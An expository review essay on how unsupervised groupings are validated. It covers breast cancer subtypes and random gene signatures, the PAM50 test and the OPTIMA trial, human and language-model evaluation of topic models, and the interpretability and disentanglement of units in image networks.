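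The disagreement probably arises partly because many tumours lie between subtypes. *TP53 mutation status and gene expression profiles are powerful prognostic markers* compared 80 tumours with the average profile of each of five subtypes. The similarities changed gradually from one tumour to the next, and individual tumours had elements of several profiles. The boundary of a subtype such as luminal A may therefore be somewhat arbitrary.

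### Random genes also predict survival

A difference in survival between groups is weaker evidence than it seems, even when the groups are clearly separated. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) studied *signatures*, lists of genes whose combined activity is used as a marker of something, such as stem cells or a lack of oxygen. Researchers had argued in hundreds of cancer studies that a mechanism matters in human patients because its signature predicted their outcomes.

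Venet and colleagues used data from 295 patients of the Netherlands Cancer Institute. For each gene signature, they used PCA to reduce the activity of its genes to one number per patient, split the patients at the median and compared the survival of the two halves. They began with three signatures that had nothing to do with cancer, and all three predicted survival. The signatures came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat, and skin cells taken from different parts of the body.

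The researchers then built a *random baseline* from signatures made of randomly chosen genes. Of these signatures, 77% gave a p-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if gene activity had nothing to do with survival, and 30% gave a p-value below 0.00001. Over 90% of the random signatures with more than 100 genes were significant.

They also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. A published signature passed if it predicted survival better than 95% of the random ones. Twenty-eight of the 47 failed, and 11 did worse than the median random signature.

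Venet and colleagues' explanation is *proliferation*, the rate at which cells divide. Doctors have long known that fast-growing breast tumours are more dangerous. As an index of proliferation, the researchers used the median activity of the 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissues most closely followed that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. In the tumours, 58% of the genes on the microarray were correlated with this index.

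This makes it hard to pick a large set of genes that does not measure proliferation. Suppose every gene has a correlation of only 0.3 with proliferation and the rest of its activity is independent noise. The average of ten such genes has a correlation of 0.70 with proliferation, and the average of a hundred has 0.95, because averaging reduces the noise but keeps the shared part. Real genes share other influences too, so the effect is weaker for them.

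When Venet and colleagues removed the part of each gene's activity that the index could predict, the signatures lost nearly all their association with survival. As a control, they shuffled the index among patients before removing it, and the association remained. They compare the problem to the correlation between life expectancy and television sets per household across countries. Both are associated with national wealth, so the correlation is not evidence that television improves health.

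*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises several objections to Venet and colleagues' tests. They tested the three odd signatures on only one group of patients, and the hazard ratios were fairly low (1.8 to 2.4). They also accepted a correlation in either direction, whereas a real biological signature has to predict whether high activity is good or bad. Requiring the right direction could cut the number of random successes to a half or a quarter.

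These objections weaken the anecdotes more than the main result. A quarter of 77% is still 19%, far above 5%. Venet and colleagues also tested the 47 published signatures on a second group of patients, where only about 30% of the signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports a more favourable count, with published signatures doing better than random ones when an empirical p-value replaces the usual one. This result supports Venet and colleagues' advice to judge a signature against suitable controls, but differs from theirs on how many signatures pass.

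*Association between expression of random gene sets and survival* (Shimoni, 2018) repeated the analysis on the cancer types in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. In most of them, random genes predicted survival more often than expected. This time, removing a proliferation signature did not remove the effect, and Shimoni proposes that subtypes may explain it. If tumours fall into groups that differ in thousands of genes and also in survival, a random hundred genes will include many that differ between the groups. Random genes would then predict survival because the subtypes exist, but survival would be a poor guide to which list of genes best defines those subtypes.

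### From clusters to a clinical test

A hospital can't rebuild a clustering tree and have five experts read it for every new patient. *Supervised Risk Predictor of Breast Cancer Based on Intrinsic Subtypes* (2009) introduced PAM50, which replaces the tree with a fixed rule based on 50 genes. Parker and colleagues developed the rule using 189 prototype samples, then tested how well it predicted outcomes in 761 patients who had received no drug treatment. PAM50 assigns a new tumour to the subtype whose average profile it most resembles. For example, a tumour with a correlation of 0.62 with luminal A and 0.60 with luminal B is labelled luminal A.

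The groups found by unsupervised learning thus became labels for supervised learning. Everyone who applies the same rule to the same data now gets the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong, and other rules give other answers. Weigelt and Reis-Filho (2010) report that different predictors reliably agreed only on basal-like tumours. Sontrop, Reinders and Moerland, in *Breast cancer subtype predictors revisited*, tried to address this disagreement by building reference sets from the tumours on which several predictors agreed. These sets give a new predictor cleaner labels but leave out the borderline tumours, for which an answer would be most useful.

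According to *Decoding Breast Cancer*, researchers no longer count one of the original four groups, normal breast-like, as a subtype because its samples were contaminated with healthy tissue or healthy DNA. Repeating the clustering on new patients did not expose the mistake, because surgeons everywhere remove some healthy tissue along with a tumour. *Intrinsic molecular signature of breast cancer in a population-based cohort* reports five subtypes again in 412 Swedish patients. *Identification of a nuclear transcriptional module associated with ERα and E2F/FOXM1 signaling*, from August 2026, describes a PAM50 analysis that still sorts tumours into five subtypes, including normal-like.

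The US Food and Drug Administration approved Prosigna, the commercial version of PAM50, in 2013, according to *Genomic Assays in Node Positive Breast Cancer Patients*. Besides the subtype, Prosigna gives a risk of recurrence score from 0 to 100. *Biomarkers in Breast Cancer* explains that the score also accounts for proliferation, tumour size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes.

The randomised trial OPTIMA, whose first results were presented in May 2026, tested whether doctors can use this score to decide who needs chemotherapy. Breast Cancer Aotearoa Coalition's *OPTIMA trial shows some can safely avoid chemotherapy* (2026) reports that the 4,429 participants were over 40, had tumours with the oestrogen receptor but without excess HER2, and would normally have been offered both chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Half were assigned to both treatments. In the other half, patients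 scoring above 60 also received both, while those scoring 60 or less received hormone treatment alone.

The trial tested whether test-guided treatment was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than standard treatment by more than a margin fixed in advance. It was, and The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial Shows Noninferiority for Test-Guided Chemotherapy Decisions* (2026) reports that patients with low scores could safely skip chemotherapy. AJMC's *OPTIMA* (2026) puts their share at roughly two-thirds. This is much stronger evidence than a gap between survival curves, because patients were randomly assigned to test-guided or standard treatment.

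UNC Health's *Hormone therapy or chemotherapy* (2026), from the institution where the test originated, credits the trial with showing that Prosigna accurately predicts who benefits from chemotherapy. The trial's design supports only half of that claim, because patients with high scores received chemotherapy in both arms and can't be compared with similar patients who went without it. The median follow-up was four years, which is short for a cancer that can return much later.

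Doctors in OPTIMA acted on the score, not the subtype, so the trial did not test the four subtypes themselves. Because the score also includes proliferation, the result does not show how much the subtypes contribute. The trial also excluded most basal-like and HER2-positive tumours, which the original tree had separated clearly.

Survival data and trials can show that a grouping predicts something about patients. To show that it is the best grouping, researchers would have to compare it with other groupings on the same patients, including some made from random genes, and the best one could depend on the question. In the chemotherapy trial, the clearest division for recurrence was between luminal A and all other tumours. A different division mattered for triple-negative tumours, which lack oestrogen and progesterone receptors and do not have excess HER2. *Classifications of triple-negative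 breast cancer* cites a trial of the drug capecitabine in which the hazard ratio was 0.90 for patients with basal-like tumours, so the drug made little difference, and 0.19 for the others.

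## Topic models: what happened when people were asked to judge the topics

Cancer researchers could check their clusters against patients' survival. A historian who sorts a newspaper archive into themes has no such outcome to check against, but people can read the themes and judge whether they make sense. Since 2009, researchers have measured these judgements for *topic models*, which find themes in large collections of text.

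*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the best-known topic model, usually called LDA. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It does not use word order. The topics are "latent" because nobody observes them directly, and LDA uses the Dirichlet distribution to describe how likely different mixtures are.

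Suppose someone fits LDA to a local newspaper, and two of the topics include these probabilities:

| Word | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| river | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| flood | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| rain | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| bridge | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| council | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| vote | 0.001 | 0.04 |

In an article that is 80% topic 1 and 20% topic 2, the probability that any given word is "bridge" is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.026. In general, if $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in document $d$, and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$, then

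$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}.$$

The *likelihood* is the product of these probabilities over all the words in the collection. Fitting the model roughly means searching for topics and mixtures that make the likelihood large.

One common method, Gibbs sampling, starts by assigning every word of every document to a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and picks a new topic for each. Each topic's weight is the number of other words in the document assigned to it, multiplied by how common the word is in that topic, and the method picks topics in proportion to their weights. If an article has eight other words in topic 1 and two in topic 2, and "bridge" makes up 3% of topic 1 and 1% of topic 2, the weights are 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so "bridge" goes to topic 1 about 92% of the time. (The full formula adds small constants so that no topic is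 ruled out.) After many passes, words that occur in the same documents tend to share a topic.

As with PCA, a person has to name the topics. A reader who sees "river, flood, rain, bridge" at the top of topic 1 will probably name it "floods", though "bad weather" would fit too. The same word can also be prominent in several topics. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (Murdock, 2019) shows three topics from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that all have "state" among their ten most probable words. One also has "political" and "war", another "consciousness" and "brain", and the third "quantum" and "measurement". Murdock takes them to be about political, psychological and physical states.

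Anyone can print out all of LDA's probabilities, so it is not a black box in the way that a large neural network is. It is harder to tell whether its topics match any themes that people recognise.

### Finding the intruder

Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by *held-out likelihood*, the probability that a fitted model assigns to documents left out of the fitting. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) designed two tasks to test whether models that do well on this score also produce topics that people can make sense of.

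In *word intrusion*, a judge sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people quickly pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. A topic's score is the share of judges who find the intruder. Judges did well on a topic from the *New York Times* whose top words were artist, exhibition, gallery, museum and painting. On another topic, whose top words were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, seven out of eight judges mistook "taxis" for the intruder.

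In *topic intrusion*, a judge reads the title and first few sentences of an article and sees four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the article's most probable topics, and the fourth, the intruder, is an improbable one chosen at random. The judge tries to pick out the intruder, and the score measures how far the judge's choice is from the model's topic assignments. A correct answer scores 0. If the model assigns 1% of the article to the intruder and 10% to the topic the judge picks, the score is $\ln(0.01/0.10) = -2.3$. The judges' choices matched LDA's assignments well for the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which is about a dance, and badly for "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

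Chang and colleagues fitted models with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They compared LDA with two related models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about which mixtures of topics are likely, while the correlated topic model allows some topics, such as elections and taxes, to tend to occur together. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did each ten-question job, for 7 to 15 cents.

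The correlated topic model usually had the best held-out likelihood, but its topics scored worst with the judges. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log-likelihood per word was -7.387, against -7.427 for LDA, so it gave a typical word a probability of about 1 in 1,615, compared with 1 in 1,680 for LDA. In word intrusion, judges tended to find fewer intruders as likelihood rose. In topic intrusion, the same was true of the correlated model, but the other two models' scores hardly changed with the number of topics.

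The test itself may partly explain the correlated model's poor result. Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder may come from a closely related topic, and a word about elections is hard to spot among words about taxes. The differences in likelihood were also small. The experiment does not establish that better prediction generally makes topics worse, but it gave researchers good reason to stop using likelihood as evidence that people would understand a model's topics.

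### A formula in place of judges

Asking eight people about every topic takes time and money, so researchers looked for a formula that would give similar results. *Coherence* scores measure how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large reference text, such as Wikipedia. The most widely used is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\ln P(a,b)},$$

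where $P(a,b)$ is the share of short stretches of text, typically ten words long, that contain both. Suppose "river" occurs in 2% of these stretches and "flood" in 1%. If the words had nothing to do with each other, 0.02% would contain both. If 0.5% do, that is 25 times as many, and the NPMI is 3.22/5.30, or about 0.61. Unrelated words score 0. The topic's coherence is the average over all pairs of its top words.

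*Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) compared automated coherence scores with human ratings and word intrusion tests. The correlations were positive, especially when averaged over all the topics of a model. Developers of topic models then largely stopped asking people to judge the topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested this systematically with human judges.

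The older correlations came from models like LDA, and nobody had checked whether they held for neural models. So Hoyle and colleagues fitted LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with fifty topics each. At least fifteen people judged each topic, because the researchers had calculated that eight were too few to detect realistic differences. Some did the word intrusion task, and others rated how related a topic's words were on a three-point scale.

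With Wikipedia as the reference text, NPMI correlated at 0.40 with the intrusion results and 0.44 with the ratings. Across all the versions of coherence tested, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. People agreed with each other much more closely, as one person's scores correlated on average at 0.75 with the mean of everyone else's.

A correlation of 0.4 means coherence carries some information about human judgements, but it is poor at showing which of two models is better, which is what developers were using it for. D-VAE had clearly the best NPMI score of the three models, and LDA had the second best. The human judges saw smaller differences, with D-VAE doing better on the intrusion task and LDA on ratings. In a simulation with random sets of topics, even the best coherence score showed, about a fifth of the time, significant differences where people saw no meaningful one.

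Many of D-VAE's topics consisted of specialist words. People said they knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic began "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr", abbreviations from company earnings reports. These always occur together, so the NPMI was very high (0.56), but the average rating was only 1.6 out of 3. By contrast, an LDA topic that began "city, mayor, state, new_york" had an NPMI of just 0.09, yet every judge found the intruder.

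The judges could also be wrong about a topic. LDA found one with the words bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker and weeks, and only 23% of people identified the intruder. Bedrooms and taxes seem unrelated to someone who doesn't know that the *Times* printed property listings. Someone who knew the newspaper, or who wanted to remove the listings before studying the news, would probably consider this an excellent topic. Leaving out the judges who did not know the words improved D-VAE's scores but did not make coherence agree with human judgements, and it could not help here because these are common words.

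### Different questions, different winners

The agreement of 0.75 shows only that people answer the same question similarly. It doesn't establish human judgement as a fixed standard that the formulas fail to match, because people's judgements can depend heavily on the question, as a study from March 2026 shows.

In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Ten philosophy students judged the topics. Five did word intrusion, with four topic words and one intruder. The other five did a new task, *word mixing*, in which they saw eight words and decided whether these came from one topic or two. In the newspaper model, "river, flood, rain, bridge, council, vote, budget, mayor" would be a mixture. The researchers made the task difficult by mixing very similar topics. They printed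 half the words in bold, and in a mixture all the bold words came from the same topic, so the students didn't have to sort the words themselves.

Intrusion tests whether the words of a topic belong together, while mixing mostly tests whether a model's topics differ from each other. The model Top2Vec came last on intrusion, with 69% correct, and first on mixing. BERTopic came first on intrusion, with 90%, but was among the weaker models on mixing. The coherence formula the researchers used, a relative of NPMI, ranked Top2Vec first and BERTopic second to last, nearly the reverse of the intrusion ranking. Many confidence intervals were wide, so the order of the models in between is uncertain.

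The students also agreed with each other less on the mixing task than on the intrusion task. Their raw agreement was similar, 80.3% for intrusion and 77.1% for mixing, but guessing produces far more agreement when there are only two possible answers, as in mixing. The kappa scores, which correct for this, were 0.688 for intrusion and 0.270 for mixing. By the convention that the breast cancer researchers used, the first is substantial agreement and the second is only fair. The same kind of judge can therefore be reasonably consistent in judging one property of a topic but much less consistent in judging another.

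Based on these results, a librarian might reasonably choose Top2Vec for subject headings that don't overlap, or BERTopic for headings that each make sense on their own.

### One topic, two readings

Word intrusion and ratings both assume that a topic means roughly the same thing to everyone. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, tested this by asking 36 people to name topics and explain their choices. Twelve had experience with language technology and read topics from research papers in that field. Ten knew about software design and read topics from a programming forum, and fourteen read topics from US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017. Each group read five topics.

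One Senate topic began "freedom, religious, american, history, rights, government" and included "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. One reader named it "Religious Freedom in American Government", based on the first two words, and doubted that Cuba belonged there. Another started from "Cuban", "America", "war" and "freedom", named it "Spanish-American War", and was puzzled by the words about religion. Hingmire and colleagues explain this as *anchoring and adjustment*, a habit known from research on human judgement. People settle on an idea suggested by the words they notice first, then often adjust it too little to fit the rest.

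People's backgrounds partly determine what they notice first in a topic. Readers of a topic containing the words "lock, thread, transaction" thought of operating systems or databases, depending on where they had met the words before. The news also influences what people notice. When the study took place in spring 2024, two readers connected a topic about Russia and Ukraine with the war then going on, though they knew the speeches were from 2015 to 2017. Word order matters too. One reader would have considered a different name for a topic if another term had been listed first.

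Participants also scored each topic from 0 to 100 on ten statements, such as "This topic is easy to label". The reliability of the scores was poor or moderate for eight of the fifteen topics. It ranged from 0.45 for the topic about freedom to 0.96 for one about student loans, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. These figures are for a whole group's average, which is always steadier than one person's answers. The standard conversion to a single reader gives about 0.63 for student loans and 0.06 for freedom, so one person's scores for the freedom topic are almost no help in predicting another's.

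Disagreement about what a topic means is not always a problem. Hingmire and colleagues suggest that people who analyse laws or medical documents may need consistent readings, while a range of readings may be useful for poetry. In the Senate example, though, someone could read a few of the speeches to find out whether they were about religious freedom or the Spanish-American War.

### From word lists to documents

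Language models have made it easy to check topics against documents. In *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, Tan and D'Souza (2025) used the open language models Mistral, Llama and Qwen as judges, each with 7 to 14 billion weights. As a first check, they planted an unrelated word, such as "Shakespeare", in a topic and asked the judges which words did not fit. The answers included the planted word 77% to 93% of the time, depending on the judge and the texts.

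The judges then rated topics from four models, including LDA and BERTopic. On a collection of posts from online discussion groups, with fifty topics, all three judges rated BERTopic's topics the most coherent. They also compared each topic's ten words with the documents assigned to it. Some irrelevant words are normal, because a short post can't be expected to touch on all ten, but all three judges found more of them for BERTopic than for any other model.

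The language models all ranked BERTopic last, but they disagreed widely about how bad the fit was. Of BERTopic's ten words, Mistral marked an average of 4.9 as irrelevant, Llama 7.4 and Qwen 9.8.

In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same task. Each judge read a topic's top 15 words and seven of its documents, named the topic, and then scored seven more documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted that name. This resembles how social scientists use topic models, and it tests the reader's interpretation as well as the word list. The texts were Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills from the US Congress. LDA, by then more than twenty years old, did at least as well as BERTopic and a newer neural model. NPMI did not predict which topics would do well, with correlations between -0.18 and 0.01.

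The best language models were about as good as one human judge. GPT-4o mini had a 56% chance of matching or beating a randomly chosen person at scoring Wikipedia articles, and a 65% chance for the bills. For a small Llama model, the chances were only 22% and 30%. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to choose which of two topic models described a document better, and the resulting rankings agreed closely with those from people. Researchers now rely on language models in much the same way to describe the features inside neural networks.

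Matching one person can be a low standard, however. Hoyle and colleagues ranked the topics from the bills by how well the model's document scores agreed with each judge's. One judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.09 with the average of the others. The judges were paid volunteers, not experts on legislation, and experts might have agreed more.

Hoyle and colleagues also note that their method replaces only one judge, whereas disagreement among several judges is a strong sign of a bad topic. Hingmire and colleagues had met this problem when they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate their fifteen topics. Given a description of the task and the texts, it gave the top rating, "very related", to both student loans and freedom, the topics with the most and the least reliable human scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, but a better one would have the same problem if it could return only one rating, because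 a single number cannot show that one reader would think of religious freedom and another of the Spanish-American War.

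## Image networks: why inner units cannot simply be read

People can read a topic's words even if they disagree about what the topic means. The units inside an image network produce only numbers, so researchers have to work out what each unit responds to. In a well-known early attempt, presented in 2012, researchers from Google and Stanford found a unit that responded to cat faces in a network trained on unlabeled images.

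### The cat-face unit

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained an autoencoder on ten million frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network had a billion weights, about a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The objective combined reconstruction error with a penalty that favoured sparse activations, and included nothing about cats.

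The team then tested the units on 28,409 labelled pictures, 10,000 of which showed cat faces. They counted a picture as a cat if a unit's activation exceeded a threshold, trying 20 thresholds per unit and keeping the most accurate one. The best unit was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat", so it was far from a reliable cat detector.

Searching through many units and thresholds also inflates the score, because some combination will do well by luck. The team reported accuracy on the same pictures it had used for the search. But when it ran the same search on the network with its initial random weights, the best unit reached only 66.0%, so luck explains only a small part of the gain. The best unit for human faces reached 81.7%. When the team repeated the training without the frames in which a face detector had found a face, accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the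 unit's performance depended on the faces in the videos.

Although the network learned without labels, the researchers needed labels to find units that responded to particular things. They tested for faces, cats and human bodies, partly because cats and bodies are common on YouTube, and found a unit for each. Their search would have missed any unit that responded just as reliably to something nobody had thought of.

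A longer list of concepts helps only to a limited extent. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared units with 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. They marked the parts of each picture where a unit was most active, then scored the match by dividing the area shared by the marked parts and the labelled concept by the total area the two covered. If 100 pixels are marked, a cat covers 150 and 50 are in both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Any score above 0.04 counted as a match, which is a low threshold.

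In networks trained without labels, for instance by solving picture puzzles or colouring in grey photographs, this method found many texture units but few object units. It can't show whether the other units were meaningless or responded to something that was not on the list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that responded to something unlisted would score badly.

Image networks can contain features that few people would think to look for. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual units of InceptionV1, an image network trained with labels. Some units responded to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected this feature and were confused by it at first. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations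 of the self-supervised network DINOv2 into separate features, some of which were active everywhere except on the object in question.

### One unit, several meanings

Another InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had something in common by generating images that activated the unit strongly. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared shape. A researcher whose labelled pictures showed only cats and flowers would have called this a cat unit.

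Researchers call units with several meanings *polysemantic*. These units make it hard to trace how a network reaches an answer, because the weight between two of them has no single interpretation. If each unit has five meanings, the weight connects 25 pairs of meanings.

Units that are hard to interpret also seem to be common. In a small pilot test, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sampled 100 units of DINOv3, a newer self-supervised network, and generated four images for each. The language model GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. The average rating was 2.24, and only 28% of the units counted as successes.

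Single units may not be the right thing to examine. If a layer has 256 units, its activations for a picture are a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. A researcher can just as well examine another direction in that space by taking a weighted sum of the units, as PCA does. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues picked directions at random and found that the pictures scoring highest along a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the pictures that most activated a single unit. On this evidence, researchers learn little about a particular unit by finding a theme among its top pictures.

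Zhou and colleagues got a different result. When they randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer, the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. The rotation destroyed no information. After the researchers retrained the later layers, the network classified scenes correctly 51.7% of the time with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

The two teams probably reached different results because they judged matches differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the top few pictures, while Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap across a whole dataset and saw that some rotated directions had convincing top pictures but matched the concept poorly elsewhere. Single units were therefore special in the network that Zhou and colleagues rotated, but nobody could have discovered this from the network's accuracy.

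### More features than units

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. A layer might represent each feature by a direction instead of a unit. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit more if they overlap.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Draw three arrows from the centre of a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart, and let the two units record the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the sheet. The arrows end at

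- red: (1, 0)
- green: (-0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (-0.5, -0.87)

Pure red sets the units to (1, 0). To read the colour back, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in each colour's arrow and adds the two products. This gives 1 for red and -0.5 for green and blue, and replacing negative results with zero leaves only red. For yellow, which is red plus green, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and -1 for blue. The readings for red and green are half their true strengths, but the method still identifies which colours are present.

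This encoding fails for white, because red, green and blue together add up to (0, 0), the same as black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which a dark red and a salmon pink have the same two activations. These collisions disappear if at most two of the three colours are ever present. So superposition works when features are *sparse*, meaning that only a few are active at a time. This is plausible for photographs, since very few contain many unrelated objects at once.

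Both units in the example are polysemantic. The first rises with red and falls with green and blue, while the second rises with green and falls with blue. But polysemantic units do not prove that a network uses superposition, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, a rotation can also produce them. Two features in a two-unit layer can lie at right angles, without overlapping, and still be at 45 degrees to the units, so that both units respond to both features. Nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute in a trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

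### Two sets of factors, one set of images

Rotation causes a deeper problem as well, because the training data and the objective may not determine which inner variables a network should learn.

Suppose each image in a collection shows one ball, and two hidden factors determine what it looks like: its size $s$ and its colour $c$, which runs from blue to red. The two are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator $G(s, c)$ turns them into an image. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

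$$u = \frac{s - c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s + c}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 - 1)/2 = 0, which for normal variables like these means that they are independent. So $u$ and $v$ have exactly the same distribution as $s$ and $c$. A second generator can undo the rotation before it draws the ball:

$$H(u, v) = G\!\left(\frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{v - u}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

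A ball with size 1 and colour 0 has $u = v = 0.71$. From these values, $H$ recovers size 1 and colour 0 and draws the same ball. The two generators produce the same images equally often, so even unlimited images could not show which one made them.

The inner variables still differ. Raising $s$ by 1 makes the ball bigger without changing its colour, while raising $u$ by 1 makes it 0.71 bigger and 0.71 bluer. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each of its variables follows one factor, as $s$ and $c$ do here, and *entangled* if the variables mix the factors. PCA would not help separate the factors, because the data spread out equally in every direction.

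This also works for factors that are not normally distributed, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A normal distribution looks the same from every angle, but if size and colour were spread evenly between two limits, their values would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a diamond. They therefore convert each factor to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. A ball at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for colour has normal values of 1 and 0. The rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, so the ball is at the 76th percentile of both new variables. The new variables again fill the square evenly, and each depends on both size and colour.

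The theorem by Locatello and colleagues covers any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. Such factors can always be mixed completely, in infinitely many ways, without changing their joint distribution. A method given only the images cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixtures, so a representation that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for another that makes the same images. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without *inductive biases*, or built-in assumptions, about both the model and the data. They leave open that it could still work in practice, because real images may have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

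### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks to compare six existing methods. All six are versions of the *variational autoencoder*, an autoencoder that keeps its inner variables close to independent standard normals, and each adds a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The researchers tried six penalty strengths for each method on seven sets of fairly simple images. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random numbers used in training, including the starting weights. Because the true factors were known, they could score every network on six measures of disentanglement.

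On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a bad penalty strength often beat a run with a good one.

This matters because developers who train fifty networks still need a way to recognise the best one. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a dataset with known factors and using them on another. The resulting network did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, or in 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement changed too. The figure was 80.7% when the dataset and the measure both stayed the same, but that requires labels for the dataset in question, and developers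 who have those labels have little need for an unsupervised method.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that measures of disentanglement do not always agree on which representations are disentangled. In the original experiment, higher scores also did not reliably mean that a later classifier needed fewer labelled examples, which had been one of the main reasons for wanting disentanglement.

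### Adding what the images leave out

One can avoid the theorem's conclusion by supplying more information or making stronger assumptions. Pairs of images can be enough. Suppose two images show balls of the same colour but different sizes. Then $s$ changes and $c$ does not, whereas the mixtures $u$ and $v$ both change. If training favours variables that stay the same within a pair, it will favour size and colour over the mixtures. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs like this, without requiring a record of which factors the two images share or how many.

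Researchers call this *weak supervision* because a person or a recording device still provides some information beyond the images, though much less than a full set of labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out when it is sufficient. The paper covers labels for some of the factors, pairs of images that match on a factor, and pairs in which someone has indicated which image has more of a given factor.

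Others keep the images unlabelled and assume more about how they arose. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) use independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that searches for the rotation at which the variables look least like bell curves. Mixing independent variables usually makes them look more like bell curves, so ICA can turn the diamond back into the square. It cannot do this for normal factors, which look the same after any rotation, so Nelson and colleagues assume the factors are not normal. They also assume that equal steps in the factors change the image by roughly equal amounts. This rules out converting percentiles, which stretches some parts of the square much more than others.

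They applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders and measured how closely each inner variable followed a single factor, with 1 as the best possible score. Across four datasets, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. However, they used labels to choose among the trained autoencoders, as earlier work had done for the specialised methods. The result shows that good networks exist and that ICA can improve them, but not how to find them without labels.

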